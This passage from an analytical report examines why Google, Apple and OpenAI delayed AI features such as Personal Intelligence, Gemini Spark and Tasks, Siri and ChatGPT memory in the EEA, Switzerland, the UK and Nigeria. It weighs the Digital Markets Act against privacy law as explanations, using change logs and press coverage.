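In this launch, Google treated Britain differently from the EU. That contradicts the regional explanation, which suggests that Google always releases products to the EEA, Switzerland and the UK together. Google had also separated the two with Bard, which opened to British users in March 2023 and to the EU that July, after the Irish regulator delayed the EU launch. The mobile app and Gemini in Messages, however, reached both on the same day. The EU did not get a feature before the UK in any of the cases with known dates.

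Google can therefore make a separate British release, so convenience is a weaker explanation for leaving the UK out of Personal Intelligence. The DMA plausibly explains the split in Chrome's case, because Chrome is a core platform service under the DMA and Britain has no equivalent automatic rules. But the DMA can't explain why Britain itself waited more than a year.

British users got some fairly personal features. According to Dsilva, Gemini in Chrome can draft emails with Gmail, schedule meetings in Calendar, answer questions about YouTube videos and remember past conversations. From July, a Londoner could therefore have Gemini write an email to her sister in the browser, but it still couldn't search her inbox unprompted to work out where they might like to go on holiday.

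### Apple and OpenAI

Apple won't launch its rebuilt Siri in the EU with iOS 27, the latest iPhone software, Constantin reported. Apple attributed the delay to demands that rival assistants get the same access to the system as Siri. The European Commission had rejected every proposal Apple made, including an intermediary layer between rival assistants and the phone and an 18-month rollout. The demands come from the DMA's requirement that companies open their operating systems to competitors, which also underlies Google's Android case.

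If the DMA is the reason for withholding a feature, a company should need to withhold it only in the EU. Constantin names only the EU as a place without the new Siri, but doesn't discuss British or Swiss iPhones, so it isn't certain that users there got it.

The reason for Apple's earlier delay is clearer. In 2024 Apple kept Apple Intelligence, its first set of generative AI features, off iPhones in the EU and cited the DMA. People in the UK and Switzerland could use it from the start if they set their devices to US English, and so could people in the EU on a Mac. The GDPR applies to both Macs and iPhones, but the Commission had designated the iPhone's and iPad's operating systems under the DMA, not the Mac's.

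Google's exclusion, by contrast, covers Switzerland and the UK, and it applies to Gemini on the web as well as on Android phones. That is far more than Google needed to withhold if it was worried only about Android and the DMA.

Apple's stated reason deserves some scepticism, because Apple has fought the DMA for years and benefits when customers see the law's drawbacks. The places where Apple withheld the feature are better evidence than its explanation, and in 2024 they were consistent with it.

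OpenAI's delay looks more like Google's. In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a subscriber's past conversations, but left out the EEA, Switzerland and the UK. It said those places required extra outside reviews to comply with local rules, and it released the feature there about a month later. OpenAI wasn't a gatekeeper, so the DMA can't have been the reason. Of the cases compared here, this is perhaps the best evidence that a company may group these markets because of privacy law, which is similar in the EEA and the UK and at least related in Switzerland.

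ChatGPT's memory is a less useful guide to how long Google should need, because it used only what people had typed into ChatGPT. That makes it comparable to Memories, and the UK got Google's import tools for such chats in about five weeks. Launching a feature that uses people's inboxes is harder.

### Spark and the same four markets

Gemini Spark, Google's agent for running errands, followed nearly the same course as Personal Intelligence. Google announced it on 19 May 2026 for Ultra subscribers in the US. According to Google's change log, *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026), the company began releasing Spark on 17 June everywhere Gemini was available except Australia, Canada, the EEA, Hong Kong, India, Japan, Nigeria, South Korea, Switzerland and the UK. The log shows that by 14 July only the EEA, Nigeria, Switzerland and the UK were still excluded.

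Personal Intelligence excluded six markets in late April. Google added Australia and South Korea within weeks, leaving four by late May, and its product page still lists those four. A brief local check or a plan to launch in stages could explain the short waits. The obstacle in the remaining four seems more serious, or at least slower to fix.

On 30 July, Google opened Spark to subscribers of the cheaper Pro plan in more than 160 additional countries. *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* (Coimbra and Dsilva, 2026) announced this without mentioning Europe. It also announced a version for American users that can use saved passwords and logged-in accounts, for example to start booking a flight, and that hands payments back to the user. Security might be a reason to hold back that ability, but Google held back all of Spark in Europe.

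PPC Land's *Gemini Spark blocks EU and UK users as Google adds 160 countries* uses Google's support pages to confirm the four exceptions, but finds no reason or timeline for them. It says Google has linked other delays in the region to EU compliance obligations, though it doesn't identify them.

The same four markets appear together a third time in Google's plans for new school settings. *History and Personalization in Search services for Workspace for Education users* describes these settings, which control whether Google saves a student's activity in Search and Maps and uses it for recommendations. Google planned to start releasing them in November everywhere except the EEA, Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria, where it expects to launch in 2027.

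This makes it even less likely that Nigeria's place on the Personal Intelligence page is a forgotten entry. Google seems to be using the same list for several features that personalise a service or act for the user. Nigeria isn't on the lists of exceptions from February 2024 or March 2025, so Google must have added it later. Google doesn't give a reason on any of these pages.

Google delayed the school settings in the same four markets, even though it says it doesn't use this history to train generative AI models. If all three exclusions have the same cause, it probably isn't training on people's data. But the causes may differ. Google already runs a separate system in the EU for linking services, and fitting new settings into that system could take time by itself.

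### Tasks and the promise of Europe next

Google later renamed Spark's errand-running feature Tasks and began offering it without a subscription. In *Put Gemini to work for you*, Woodward (2026) announced on 17 November that it was free in six countries, which Simons lists as Australia, Canada, India, Japan, South Korea and the US. On 2 December, Woodward announced 184 more markets, bringing the total to 190, and said Google hoped to enable Tasks in Europe next.

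Three days later, Kárník (2026) reported in *Agent Gemini Tasks je nově zdarma ve 190 zemích*, written for a Czech Android site, that Gemini Tasks was still missing in Czechia and the rest of the EEA. Kowalski (2026) says in *Gemini Tasks Is Now Free in 190 Countries* that the UK was left out too.

Woodward credited the expansion to new Gemini models. That is plausible, since an agent that works through long errands costs more to run than a chatbot, and free users don't pay for it. It suggests that Google delayed Spark in some countries until it had cheaper or better models, rather than for legal reasons. It doesn't explain Europe's absence, because by July Google was willing to sell Spark to subscribers almost everywhere else.

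The word "next" also doesn't specify a date. In December 2023, Google promised Europe an upgraded model for Bard "in the near future" and delivered it in about two months. In March 2025, Citron wrote that Google would give all Gemini users the past-chats feature "in the coming weeks" and listed no countries as exceptions. Free users in most of the world waited until February 2026, and British users waited until 29 April 2026, more than 13 months after he wrote that.

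Kárník notes that Tasks can sort a user's mail, so it has to process messages from people who never agreed to this, as Personal Intelligence does. If Google released Tasks in Europe but not Personal Intelligence, it would be harder to argue that processing those messages was the obstacle.
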